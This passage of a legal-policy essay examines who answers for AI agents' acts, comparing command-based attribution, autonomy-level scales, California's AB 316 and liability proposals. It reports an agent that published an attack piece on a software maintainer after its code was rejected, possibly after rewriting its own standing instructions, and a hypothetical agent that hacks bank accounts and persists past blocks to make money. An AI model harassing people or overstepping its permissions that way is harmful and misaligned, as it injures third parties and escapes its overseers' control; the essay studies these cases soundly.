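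Suppose a stranger does this, and the woman's agent orders six kettles instead of one. The stranger may have acted before or after she asked for a kettle. On the simple form of command dependence, the extra kettles are the stranger's act, because the stranger's words produced them. The innocent-agent doctrine in criminal law similarly treats a person who commits a crime through somebody innocent as having committed it personally. But the shop sold the kettles in good faith and will want to be paid, and the stranger may be impossible to find. Under the UN's Model Law, the shop could argue that the woman was using the agent to buy kettles, so the purchase is hers.

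In another case, nobody meant to give the agent an order. A cookery writer advises readers always to keep a spare kettle, and the agent reads the article and buys two. The last human act before the second purchase might be publishing that article years earlier, for human readers. The sensible answer is to attribute the second kettle to the woman, even though nobody commanded it, because her software misread a web page and she bears the risk of that as she would with any other malfunction. Attributing it to the writer would be absurd.

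### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

A case from February 2026 combined several of these arrangements. An OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, closed the request. According to his account, quoted in Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026), the project accepts new code only if a human is involved who can show that they understand it. The agent then posted a 1,100-word article attacking him on its blog, and later posted an apology.

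In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh reports that the piece appeared eight hours into 59 hours of continuous activity by the agent, which he considers good evidence that it was acting autonomously. The person who ran the agent later came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh published that person's statement and the agent's standing instructions in a follow-up.

The instructions did not tell the agent to attack anyone. They called it a "scientific programming God" and told it to have strong opinions, support free speech, and not "stand down" or let humans or AI bully or intimidate it. The "only real rule" was not to be an "asshole" or leak private information, and everything else was "fair game".

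The operator described the project as a social experiment. The agent's job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software. The operator had told it to set timers for almost everything, manage those timers itself and blog frequently about its work. When it reported a comment on its code, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reviewing the post beforehand. The operator's published statement includes the line "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the context suggests a "not" is missing. The operator told the agent to "act more professional" after the criticism began, and left it running for six days after the attack.

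This account may be untrue, because the operator is anonymous and nobody has produced a full record of the agent's activity. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that there was no agent at all. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* describes a similar incident, in which an agent wrote several blog posts complaining about the editors who had banned it.

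If the operator's account is right, the human act that set off the attack was Shambaugh's own decision to close the request. A test based on the last human act would therefore identify Shambaugh, the victim. The test has to be based on instructions instead, and the nearest relevant ones were the operator's general orders to answer comments and keep a blog.

Even those orders may not all have come from a person. The file of standing instructions ended with an invitation for the agent to update it, and the operator did not know when the lines about standing down and free speech were added or changed. Spelling mistakes elsewhere in the file suggest that a human wrote some of it, but the agent may have added "Don't stand down", the line that best explains the attack.

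Shambaugh argues that the exact degree of autonomy matters little to everyone else, because harassment that takes little effort and can't be traced is dangerous either way. This is true of the harm, but a court would care whether the operator ordered the attack. He calls the post defamatory, and an American defamation claim usually requires at least negligence about whether a statement is true. An operator who ordered the attack would be responsible for it in the ordinary way. One who never saw it could still have been careless in giving an agent a public blog, combative instructions and repeated orders not to ask before replying. That claim would rest on how the operator set up and supervised the agent, and would not require a command to attack.

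### A command given in advance

In Britain, a standing order is a customer's instruction to a bank to pay somebody a fixed sum at regular intervals. A payment made a year after the instruction is still authorized. Similarly, a thermostat acts on a temperature that somebody chose long before, and B2C2's trading program in *Quoine* used a price that its programmer had set before the market failed. If these are still tools, it is hard to see why an AI agent started by a timer would not be one.

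OpenClaw's *Standing orders* uses the same phrase as the banks for an arrangement in which the user gives the agent "permanent operating authority" over a program of work, such as compiling a report every Friday. Fang Yu, a data governance specialist at the Internet Society of China, takes a similar view of AI tools in general. *美国法院撤销智能体访问禁令 或为代理式AI创新松绑* (Yang, 2026) quotes Fang as saying that even smarter and more automated tools still act on the user's instructions, or on an intention they have identified, with the user's authorization.

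There is also a practical reason to count old instructions. If a purchase triggered by a timer didn't count as the user's, anyone could avoid paying by scheduling an order for half an hour later.

### A test that everything passes

Every machine runs because a person once switched it on. If any earlier human act counts as the command, every machine passes the test, however it behaves. A human accountant could pass it too, since she started work because an employer hired her ten years ago. A test that a thermostat, an OpenClaw agent and an accountant all pass is no use for deciding which of them is a tool.

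In a related argument, Arbel and colleagues say that calling AI agents "mere tools" explains less and less, because agents make many decisions that no human thinks of, reviews or approves. Winston Ma, who teaches law at New York University, compares OpenClaw agents to trustees in Bloomberg Government's *OpenClaw Raises Questions on AI Agents Acting as Trustees* (2026). A trustee's duty runs "continuously, not just when instructed". The comparison captures how much discretion these agents have, but as Ma accepts, no court can enforce a trustee's duties against an AI agent.

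A defender of the test could reply that its purpose was always to find a responsible person, and that a month-old instruction can be used to identify that person as well as a new one. This is a fair reply, but the defender must then drop the second step of the usual inference, from the command to the machine's lack of a will, and is left only with a rule that whoever sets up a machine answers for it. That may be a good rule, but it needs a justification other than the machine's dependence on commands.

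The comparison with the bank is also limited. A bank's standing order fixes the recipient, the amount and the date, so the bank has nothing to choose when a payment falls due. The thermostat and B2C2's program also had closely specified responses. An instruction such as "Keep my kitchen supplied" leaves the recipient, amount and date open, so the content of an instruction matters more than its age.

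OpenClaw similarly recommends that a standing order state what the agent may do, when it should act, which actions need approval and when it must stop and ask. It warns users against beginning with "do whatever you think is best". Yet one of its own examples shows how supervision can end on a schedule. The owner reviews all of the agent's social media posts for 30 days, after which the agent has "standing approval". From then on, the owner is connected to new posts only through having reviewed earlier ones.

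Roman law treated specific and general authority differently, as Mukherjee and Chang recall. If a slave made a deal on the master's direct orders, the master was liable for all of it. If the slave made it while managing a fund the master had handed over, the master was liable only up to the fund's value. Slavery was abhorrent, but the rule shows that a legal system can attribute a deal to someone and still let the kind of authority they gave determine how much they owe. Modern contract rules for automated systems generally bind the user to the whole deal.

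### Where existing law runs out

Existing reasoning can handle a timer attached to a narrow instruction, such as buying the same coffee every Monday. For contracts, it can also handle broad instructions, because neither the American statute nor the UN's Model Law makes the outcome depend on how recently the user told the program to act. The same reasoning covers agents that prompt themselves within a task, agents triggered by an event, and sub-agents that all work for one user. If a stranger plants an instruction, the stranger's own responsibility is fairly clear.

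It is much less clear whether an innocent user must also pay for what the stranger's instruction made her agent do. The legal position of sub-agents that serve several people at once is also unsettled, because more than one person's command may have caused the same act. An agent that rewrites its own standing instructions raises the same difficulty as Allen and Widdison's widget computer.

Rules that require intention are a problem for all these arrangements. In Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), Mike Masnick considers who is liable if an agent running on its own hacks somebody, under a headline warning users that they might be liable. After *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the owner of an agent that starts running at 4 a.m. might count as the person who accesses the websites it visits, but it would be hard to prove that she intended to access one she had never heard of.

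Developers can make it clearer what an old instruction authorized. Since OpenClaw 2.0 in October 2026, the tools connected to a scheduled job keep only the authority they had when the user created or last reauthorized the job, according to dsebastien's notes. A court could then see what the user had allowed and when, but not whether the user would still have wanted it when the job ran.

Suppose the woman dies ten days after telling her agent to keep the kitchen supplied. Up to 960 of the month's 1,440 runs remain, and the agent may keep buying food until somebody turns it off or her card stops working. A legal agent's authority generally ends when the principal dies, but this software was never a legal agent. Every purchase still traces back to her command. A shop that delivered in good faith might ask her estate to pay, and her executor would answer that she could not buy anything after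 her death.

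## Proposals to grade autonomy by degree

A test based only on whether a person once gave a command puts a thermostat and an AI agent in the same class. Several researchers have proposed grading autonomy by degree instead, so the law could distinguish an agent that asks for approval before every step from one that works alone overnight. Many of them borrow from the levels engineers use for self-driving cars.

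The international standards organization ISO (2021) published those levels jointly with the engineering society SAE International. They run from 0, no automation, to 5, full automation. At level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must stay engaged. At level 3 it drives itself under certain conditions, and the driver must be ready to take over. At level 4 it needs no driver under those conditions, and at level 5 it never needs one. A single number works fairly well for cars because they all do the same job, but an AI agent may edit a file, send an email and pay a bill within a minute, and it may have different permissions for each.

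### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to work without its user's involvement. They name each level after the user's role, and illustrate all five with a request for help in understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy:

1. Operator: the user plans and directs the research, and the agent helps when asked, for example by summarizing a report.
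2. Collaborator: the user and the agent share the planning and the work, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time.
3. Consultant: the agent plans and does the work but asks for advice, such as which literature to explore. The user can request changes but may be unable to take over.
4. Approver: the agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential.
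5. Observer: the agent makes every decision. The user can read its logs and switch it off, but cannot otherwise intervene.

Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the request, so all five levels begin with one. How a task starts therefore does not distinguish level 1 from level 5, and an agent that starts on a timer every half hour has no obvious place on the scale. The user can also be another AI system. A sub-agent that takes orders from a model at every step would be at level 1 even if no human was involved, so a court that treated level 1 as proof of human control could be wrong.

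Feng and colleagues keep the model, its software and its computer the same at all five levels. This supports their main claim, that autonomy is a design choice separate from capability. An agent that must consult its user before each action has little autonomy, however capable it is, while a program that can only do arithmetic has a lot if it runs unsupervised in the background. The distinction is useful for attribution because a developer who could have built the agent to ask first can't present its independence as an unavoidable result of technical progress. But many users can turn approvals off, as some users of Claude Code do, so the choice is not always the developer's.

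Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates" so that other people can rely on the levels. A developer would submit an agent to an outside body, such as a government agency or a nonprofit, with evidence that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher. The body would run its own tests and certify a maximum level for that specific combination of model, prompts, outside software and environment. The developer would have to renew the certificate if it later gave the agent a way to alter a database.

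The proposed test fits the paper's definition poorly because it makes an agent's level depend on its capability. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks without help, and an agent that does well enough is at level 5. Otherwise the evaluator adds approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration until the agent succeeds, and the help it needed determines its level. If two agents never consult anyone but one makes many more mistakes, that one fails the first round and receives a lower level, even though its developer designed it to be just as independent.

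### Levels tied to liability

Soder, Smakman and colleagues (2025) propose a scale meant for courts in *An Autonomy-Based Classification*, published by the European think tank interface and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. Their scale also has five levels, but these depend on more than the user's role. They take into account how broad the agent's job is, how much access it has to outside systems, and who decides when and how it acts. Because it covers who decides when the agent acts, the scale is one of the few to consider initiation directly.

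The proposal's rule of thumb is that liability stays with the user at levels 1 to 3 and moves away from the user at levels 4 and 5. But in the executive summary, responsibility starts to shift at level 3. This discrepancy matters a great deal to anyone using a level 3 agent, and it would need to be resolved before a court could apply the proposal.

Soder and colleagues do not want to excuse users entirely at level 5, because people might then deploy very autonomous agents carelessly. They also expect the scale to improve design. If level 5 agents had to meet a higher standard of care, a developer might prefer to build a level 3 or 4 agent that asks for approval before paying for anything.

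They take British vehicle law as their model, although they draw several lines and the Automated Vehicles Act draws only one. They acknowledge that AI agents have no equivalent of the authorization the Act requires for cars. A year after Parliament passed the Act, the law firm SHMA (2025) reported that most of it was not yet in force. The Act is a thoughtful precedent, but at that point it offered almost no evidence of what happens when liability moves from a user to a developer.

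### Profiles and code inspection

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, think one scale is not enough, so they give each system four scores from 0 to 5. The autonomy score adapts the levels of driving automation. The efficacy score measures how much the system can change its environment and how much that environment matters to people. The other two scores cover the complexity of the goals it can pursue and the range of work it can do.

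AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, scores 3 for autonomy, the same as the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet with access to outside software. But AlphaGo scores only 1 for efficacy, because it can affect only a game, while Claude scores 3. A single autonomy level would hide this difference. The scores are less consistent on whether a system needs a person to start each task. ChatGPT-3.5 gets 2 for autonomy, partly because it does. A Waymo driverless taxi gets 4, although it also waits for someone to book a ride.

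Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, score an agent by reading the code of its scaffold, without running it. They rate five features as showing lower, middle or higher autonomy:

- the actions the agent can take
- the environment it runs in
- whether its rounds of work have a fixed limit
- how often it consults a human
- what records it leaves for people to check

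They tried the method on applications built with AutoGen, an open-source agent framework. AutoGen's setting for human input can be "always", "terminate" or "never". Three researchers scored ten applications, and seven received the highest autonomy rating for human involvement, which is given to agents that never consult the user.

The researchers agreed reasonably well overall, scoring 0.64 on a statistical measure where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They scored only 0.30 on the actions an agent could take, partly because developers can add their own software to the framework. This is a serious weakness for legal use, since one of the first things a judge would want to know is what the agent was able to do.

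### One coding assistant under four schemes

Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant to tidy an old project. The assistant runs on her laptop with internet access and stops after a fixed number of rounds. It edits files and runs code without asking but needs her approval to delete a file, and it keeps a log. In one afternoon it edits 40 files and asks to delete three. The researchers have not rated this assistant, but their criteria suggest the following ratings.

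| Scheme | Likely rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Level 4 of 5 | The programmer's main role is to approve consequential actions. |
| Soder and colleagues | Level 3 or 4 of 5 | The assistant chooses how to do the work, but it has a built-in check. |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Autonomy 3, efficacy 3, goal complexity 4, generality 2 or 3 | It does most of the work alone but relies on her for critical decisions. |
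| Cihon and colleagues | Higher for actions and environment, middle for the other three features | It can run any code on an unprotected laptop, but it has some limits and approvals. |

The uncertainty between levels 3 and 4 matters because the level could decide who is liable. If one of the edits destroys a client's data, the programmer is liable at level 3 under the rule of thumb, but liability starts to shift to the developer at level 4.

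The schemes also differ in how they treat a change in the assistant's environment. If the programmer confines the assistant to a sealed-off part of her laptop, Cihon and colleagues would lower its environment score, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel might lower its efficacy rating. Feng and colleagues would leave it at level 4, because her role is the same. That is reasonable for a measure of human involvement, but it makes the level a poor guide to how much damage the assistant could do.

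If she turns off the deletion approvals, the code-inspection score for human involvement rises to the highest rating. The assistant's level on Feng and colleagues' scale is unclear, because she no longer approves anything but can still interrupt the assistant and give it new instructions, which level 5 does not allow. No level fits this arrangement well, even though it is common among experienced programmers.

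### A loop or a scale

Osmond and Jego reject the idea behind all these scales. They argue that a model becomes autonomous when a developer puts it in an agent loop and connects it to outside systems, which they see as a change of structure rather than a step up a scale. By their definition, a huge model that only writes text has no agency, while a smaller, older one that works in a loop and can alter a database has a great deal. They want regulators to examine the loop, the permissions and the access controls. They also warn that defining agentic AI as level 4 or 5 would create a "safe harbour" for level 3 systems that already plan and carry out a series of actions.

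Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scores support this concern. ChatGPT-3.5 could only write text, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could operate a computer, yet their scores differ by one point on autonomy and one point on efficacy. A regulator who looked only at the scores could easily miss the most important difference between the two systems.

The best reply uses Osmond and Jego's own account of autonomy as the absence of a human confirmation step between the model's output and the resulting action. A loop can include that step before every action, some actions or none. The employer looking for a receptionist approved two of her agent's 150 tool calls. A second agent with the same loop and the same access could also have asked her about each of the 31 rejections. The two agents would have the same structure, but the difference would matter a great deal to a rejected applicant. The loop is therefore a good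 test of whether a system is an agent, and agents can still be graded by their confirmation steps.

This reply supports grading each kind of action more than grading whole agents. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) does this for medical software, applying five levels to each pairing of a task with an action. One important boundary between levels depends on whether a clinician has authorized the action in the particular case. Under this scheme, the coding assistant's deletions would count as "human-confirmed execution", and its edits would be one level higher, as "bounded delegated action". If an edit destroyed the client's data, the court would have a rating for the act that caused the harm. Feng and colleagues' level 4, by contrast, describes the programmer as an approver, although she approved none of the 40 edits.

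Practitioners have reached similar conclusions. In *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, Zeltser (2026) advises security teams to set an agent's authority separately for each kind of action, and to record the level, who is accountable for it and when the permission expires. An expiry date would also help with agents that keep acting on months-old instructions. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, Osmani (2026) considers a popular autonomy scale for programmers outdated because it measures trust in a single agent, while some programmers now run many at once.

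### Levels as evidence in court

A court would have to establish, perhaps years later, the agent's level of autonomy at the time of the disputed act. Code inspection is the most practical method if somebody kept the code and settings, but it shows what the agent could do, not what happened. A certificate would be good evidence about the version the outside body tested, but the other side would ask what the developer or user had changed since. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe their efficacy ratings as heuristics for use in advance, and they offer no rule for turning four scores into a decision about who pays.

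The scale from Soder and colleagues is the closest to a legal test, but it is partly circular. They want the level to help a court work out how much control the user had, yet the court must decide who controlled when and how the agent acted before it can choose the level.

Developers could manipulate most of these schemes. A developer who wants users to stay liable could add approval requests until the product looks like a level 3 agent. Soder and colleagues hope this incentive will lead to better controls, and it may produce some, but a pop-up box is much easier to build than a real limit on what an agent can do. Code inspection has a similar loophole. An AutoGen agent set to "always" asks for human input after every step, but if the developer has also set an automatic reply, the agent may continue after a delay. The setting then indicates low autonomy even if nobody ever answers. A certificate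 is harder to manipulate because an outsider tests the agent, though a developer could still make the agent ask for help it doesn't need.

The schemes are harder to apply when a user stops reading the requests. Suppose the assistant asks separately to delete each of 300 files, and the programmer clicks "approve" every time without looking. Feng and colleagues would probably still put the assistant at level 4 because they grade its design, though they list such rubber-stamping as an open problem. The code-inspection score stays the same because the code has not changed. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy score arguably rises, since the assistant no longer gets any real input on critical decisions. Soder and colleagues focus on the control that users can realistically exercise, so 300 requests in an afternoon might raise the level where three would not. Liu and Liu require authorization to be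 informed, and approving requests unread would not meet that standard.

It is better for legal purposes if an agent's autonomy level stays the same when a user stops paying attention, because otherwise she could shift liability to the developer by being careless. Under British law, the person in the driving seat of a self-driving car loses immunity for acts that take place after the car has validly asked her to take over and the transition period has ended, according to JD Supra's *Robotaxis, ADAS and the regulatory framework for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain*. A court could treat an ignored approval request in the same way. However, a car that constantly asked its driver to take over would be of little use, whereas an agent can ask for approval so often that any reasonable person would stop reading the requests. Part of the fault would then lie in the design. A court could treat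 the level as a description of how the developer built the agent, and decide separately whether a reasonable user could have kept up with its requests.

### Adoption by regulators and standards bodies

By late 2026, standards bodies had adopted detailed levels mainly for machines that do one kind of job. Besides the driving levels, ISO (2025) has set levels of automation and autonomy for earth-moving machinery, in a standard that defines terms but imposes no requirements. For AI in general, the AI Standards Hub cites a draft international standard that classes automated systems on a range from direct external control to no external control.

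A later specification, ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), deals with how people can regain or share control of a system. A court might find this more useful than a numerical grade of autonomy, because it bears directly on whether somebody could have stopped the act.

Among regulators, the ICO and its British partners used five levels in their joint paper of March 2026. Singapore published a governance framework for agents in January 2026, which *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026) presents as guidance to organizations. According to the law firm CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, agents should seek approval at significant checkpoints and before specified actions, and human involvement should increase with the complexity of the task. Anthropic's customers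 showed the opposite pattern. Fintech News Singapore reported that the Singapore regulator also warned that people may trust an agent too much once it has performed reliably, which is when they are most likely to stop reading its requests.

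## Proposals to assign responsibility whatever the degree of autonomy

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments on causation and blame. In one, members of the public considered a story in which a user tells an AI system to make money and leaves it unsupervised, and the system makes the money by hacking into bank accounts. The system's developer had skipped security tests that could have revealed the danger.

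A court using a graded scale would first have to decide how autonomous the system was. Several legislators and scholars would skip that step and assign responsibility for the harm directly. We can compare their proposals by adding a few details to the hacking story. Suppose two banks blocked the system, which then got into a third and took $9,000 from a customer's account. Nobody can recover the money, and she wants someone to pay her back.

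### Barring the defense of autonomy

California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026 as Civil Code section 1714.46, applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. Such a defendant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The statute sets no threshold of autonomy, because it defines AI, much as the EU's AI Act does, as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy".

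The legislature acted before there was a real need. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no defendant who had won with this defense, and cites Air Canada's argument about its chatbot as an example of an attempt. The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) calls the law a "simple but powerful guardrail", but one of the bill's supporters told the committee that it would not make any plaintiff's case easier to prove.

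The business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that courts would exclude all evidence about how an AI system behaved. The California Legislature amended the bill on September 2, 2025, to clarify that defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of "any other person or entity".

If the bank customer sues in California, neither the user nor the developer can argue in defense that the system did it alone. She must still prove her case, for example by showing that one of them was careless and that the carelessness led to her loss. The developer may lawfully reply that it was not careless because no reasonable company would have expected a request for money to end in hacking. This defense is close to the one the statute forbids, since a jury could hear much the same evidence about the system's independence in support of either.

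*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues, in the customer's favour, that foreseeability concerns the kind of harm, not the exact way it happens. Companies have now published reports of incidents in which agents exceeded their instructions, so an agent's unpredictability is part of the risk that a firm should foresee. This argument is persuasive against a developer, which follows such reports closely, but less so against an ordinary user who has never read one.

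California's AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, but it does not determine who pays. The developer can still blame the user for leaving the system unsupervised, and the user can blame the developer for skipping the tests. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", which is fair. The main objection is that it removes a defense that was already failing and leaves the customer with the same difficulties as before.

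A plaintiff can often avoid the question of autonomy by suing over a company's own decisions. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI for developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of deceptive claims about safety. Blycha and colleagues link the suit to several alleged cyberattacks, including one in July on the AI company Hugging Face. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says that the breach lasted for days and that 15 states have demanded answers. California's theory requires proof that OpenAI ran dangerous tests without enough protection, or misled the public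 about them, but not that anyone ordered an attack.

### Denying AI systems legal personhood

Mukherjee and Chang note that Idaho passed a law against granting personhood to AI in 2022 and Utah did so in 2024. These laws prevent the bank customer from suing the machine itself, but they don't give her another defendant or change what she must prove.

In 2017 the European Parliament recommended that the European Commission consider giving the most sophisticated robots the status of "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they caused. The Commission did not adopt the idea, and EU advisory bodies warned that it would let people escape liability.

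A ban on AI personhood may be easy to get around. Gervais and Nay (2026) point out in *The Phantom Agent* that under the law of several American states, an AI system can operate a limited liability company without continuous human oversight. The company is already a legal person, so the AI does not need to be one. If the user had put his system in charge of such a company, the customer might end up suing a business with no money. AB 316 would not prevent the user from arguing that the company was at fault, since a company is certainly an "entity".

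### Five factors for treating conduct as intentional

Gervais and Nay want courts to stop asking whether an AI system really has intentions. Courts already infer intent from outward behavior and attribute it to companies, which have no minds. They could do the same with an AI system's conduct for a particular legal purpose and make people answer for it. The proposal has five factors, which apply to the bank case as follows:

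- **Autonomy and initiative.** The wider the gap between what a person directed and what the system did, the stronger the case for treating the conduct as more than an extension of the instruction. Here the user asked for money and the system chose hacking, so the gap is wide.
- **Goal persistence.** Two banks blocked the system and it tried a third, which looks purposeful.
- **Inducement of reliance.** This factor concerns systems designed to win people's trust. It hardly matters here, because the customer never dealt with the system.
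- **Opacity.** If the developer cannot explain why the system turned to hacking, a court may draw conclusions against it or require less proof from the customer.
- **Deployment context.** Finance is one of the high-risk fields in which Gervais and Nay would accept a lower threshold.

A court applying these factors would probably treat the hacking as intentional in a civil claim, but it would not have to in a criminal trial, because the result can vary with the area of law.

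The second factor has some experimental support. Gervais and Nay put AI agents through fifty trials in which one failure followed another, and the agents never drifted from their objective. Under severe constraints, some agents switched programming languages or wrote their own cryptographic code, though their prompts suggested neither. This is good evidence that agents improvise. But the user gave the agent its objective, so the agent's persistence may connect its conduct to the user while the first factor separates them.

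Liability depends on what each party contributed. Developers are responsible for how a system behaves, deployers for the setting and safeguards, and users for how they rely on it. In the bank case, the developer would probably bear most of the loss because it skipped the tests. Gervais and Nay also accept that specific negligence may be too hard to prove, and suggest compulsory insurance or a shared compensation fund.

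Proponents of treating an AI system's conduct as intentional expect critics to say that this makes the system a legal person in all but name. They reply convincingly that the attribution applies for one legal purpose at a time, that people remain responsible, and that the system gains no right to own property or sue.

A more serious difficulty is that the five factors help to decide whether the hacking was intentional but not whose intention it was. The user wanted money and the developer wanted customers, but neither wanted to rob a bank, so a finding that the "conduct" was intentional gives no basis for choosing between them. Liability insurance also commonly excludes harm that the insured person intended, so an insurer might use the finding as a reason not to pay. Legislators could prevent this by writing an insurance rule, but a court using the five factors alone could not.

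### Operational agency

Mukherjee and Chang begin from a related worry, which is that blame tends to fall on whichever human was nearest. After the Uber crash in Tempe, prosecutors charged the safety driver and not the company, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Their test, "operational agency", treats a system's design and records as evidence about the people who built and used it. It has three parts:

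1. What the developer designed the system to pursue is evidence of intent.
2. What the system could predict, including any warnings in its logs, is evidence of what its developer should have foreseen.
3. The safeguards are evidence of how much care the developer took.

A court would then draw a diagram of the people, companies and AI systems involved. Arrows would show who influenced whom, and the court would give each arrow a heavy, moderate or light weight. An AI system would appear in the diagram but could never be liable.

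Suppose the bank system's developer had rewarded it for profit and made legality a lower priority. Its logs contain the warning "unauthorized access likely" just before the theft, and nothing in the design stopped it from using other people's passwords. The developer's arrow would be heavy, while the user's would be light because he made an innocent request. If he had told the system to get around the banks' security, his arrow would be heavy too, and his order might relieve a careful developer of liability.

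For the third part, Mukherjee and Chang use a formula from the American judge Learned Hand. A defendant is careless if *B* < *PL*, where *B* is the cost of a precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose the skipped tests would have cost $200,000 and a spree of bank thefts $15 million. With a 2% chance of a spree, *PL* is $300,000 and the developer should have run the tests. With a 1% chance, *PL* is $150,000 and skipping them was reasonable.

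Mukherjee and Chang suggest that the system's own risk estimates could supply *P* and *L*, which lawyers otherwise have to guess. But in the example, the outcome depends on whether the system estimated the risk at 1% or 2%, and a language model's estimates may not be nearly accurate enough to distinguish the two.

Operational agency works best when a design decision clearly explains an accident. In October 2023 a driverless Cruise car dragged a pedestrian trapped beneath it. Its sensors had detected her, but the software misclassified the collision and carried out a standard maneuver to pull over. No one commanded that maneuver, but investigators could find the rule in the software that triggered it.

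The customer must still prove that someone was at fault and that the fault caused her loss. If the hacking was unforeseeable and the safeguards were reasonable, Mukherjee and Chang accept that nobody is liable, and she loses the $9,000. They defend this as protection for careful developers. They also reject the complaint that their test would discourage innovation, arguing that clear standards worry businesses less than uncertain ones.

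Developers also have an incentive not to keep records, because a system that logs a warning and carries on creates evidence against its developer. Mukherjee and Chang want legislatures to require records from high-risk systems. Until that happens, Gervais and Nay's opacity factor is the better tool for a case with missing logs, because under it the absence of an explanation weighs against the company that controlled the system.

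### Treating software like an employee

Employer liability seems to offer an existing solution, since it covers even acts the employer never ordered. If the same rule applied to AI agents, the user would have to compensate the bank customer. She would only need to prove that the system was working for him and did something that would be wrongful if a person did it.

Gervais and Nay rely on this comparison, and say that employer liability treats an employee's conduct as evidence about the employer's own choices. That overstates the role of the employer's choices, since even a faultless employer has to pay, which is why the rule is useful to victims. Mukherjee and Chang think the comparison fits poorly, partly because an AI agent's independence weakens the control that makes a principal responsible. Desai and Riedl class AI agents as instruments. In *Mobley v. Workday*, the alleged agent was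 a company.

A legislature could set these difficulties aside and make users liable for AI agents as employers are for employees. It would then have to decide whether to keep the exception for frolics, in which an employee departs from the job and the employer is not liable. A human assistant who was told to raise money and robbed a bank might well be on a frolic. If the legislature kept the exception, users would escape liability for their agents' most surprising acts, which are the cases that most need a rule. If it dropped the exception, a person who made an innocent request would be liable for a crime that no employer would be liable for. The second choice is harsh, but DeMott's argument that a malfunctioning program is not on a frolic supports it.

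### Objective standards

In a 2024 article that Gervais and Nay quote, the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin compare AI programs to agents that lack intentions but create risks of harm. They note that the law already deals with such agents by either ascribing intentions to them or holding them to a standard of behavior, usually reasonableness. Gervais and Nay criticize the article for denying that AI can have intentions, although their own five factors are a way of ascribing intentions.

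Under the second method, the bank customer would not need to know what anyone intended. She could easily show that the hacking fell below a reasonable standard, but she would also have to show that the user or developer should be held responsible for it, which is harder. Lord Mance's dissent in *Quoine* shows how well an objective standard can work in a contract case.

An objective standard is hardest to accept in criminal law. In the Law Commission's example of false messages to investors, a court could hold the company to the standard of a person who had written them, but that would punish a company whose managers may have been neither dishonest nor reckless. Gervais and Nay would confine criminal law to people who knowingly exposed others to a serious and unjustifiable danger, for instance by releasing a system they knew was unsafe. That seems better, because it punishes people for decisions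 they actually made.

### Limits on delegation and liability for developers

Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg (2026) propose graded authorization for tasks, together with a list of acts that nobody may delegate to an AI agent. Such a list could simplify proof, because a business that delegated a listed act would have broken the rule however well or badly the agent performed. In the bank case, however, the user delegated the broad task of making money, not hacking or even a bank transfer, and the agent picked the method. A list of forbidden acts works only if it also covers broad tasks that could lead to them, but a rule that covered every such task would forbid much of what people buy agents to do.

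The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would instead make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Under this rule, the developer would have to pay the bank customer if she proved that the model took the money and that the theft was unintended. If she did not also have to prove carelessness, this claim would be much easier to prove than any she has now.

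If the user had secretly ordered the hacking, the theft would not be "unintended", and the developer could argue that the rule did not apply. A developer would therefore have a reason to search a user's messages for signs of bad intent. If that argument succeeded, the customer could claim against the user, who may have much less money than the developer.

Soder and colleagues' concern that excused users will be careless also applies to developer liability. A firm that releases a model's weights for anyone to download cannot control what others add to the model. But the developer is usually the only party that could have tested the model before anyone used it, and it can spread the cost of liability across all its customers.

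Strict liability for deployers would make them pay without proof of fault. Blycha and colleagues call this a "live legal question" and warn that it could discourage firms from using agents at all if the firms can't practically manage or insure the risk. They propose registering every agent to an identified legal person. The bank customer could use such a register to find out whom to approach, provided the agent was on it, but not whether that person owed her anything.

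### Making AI agents answer for themselves

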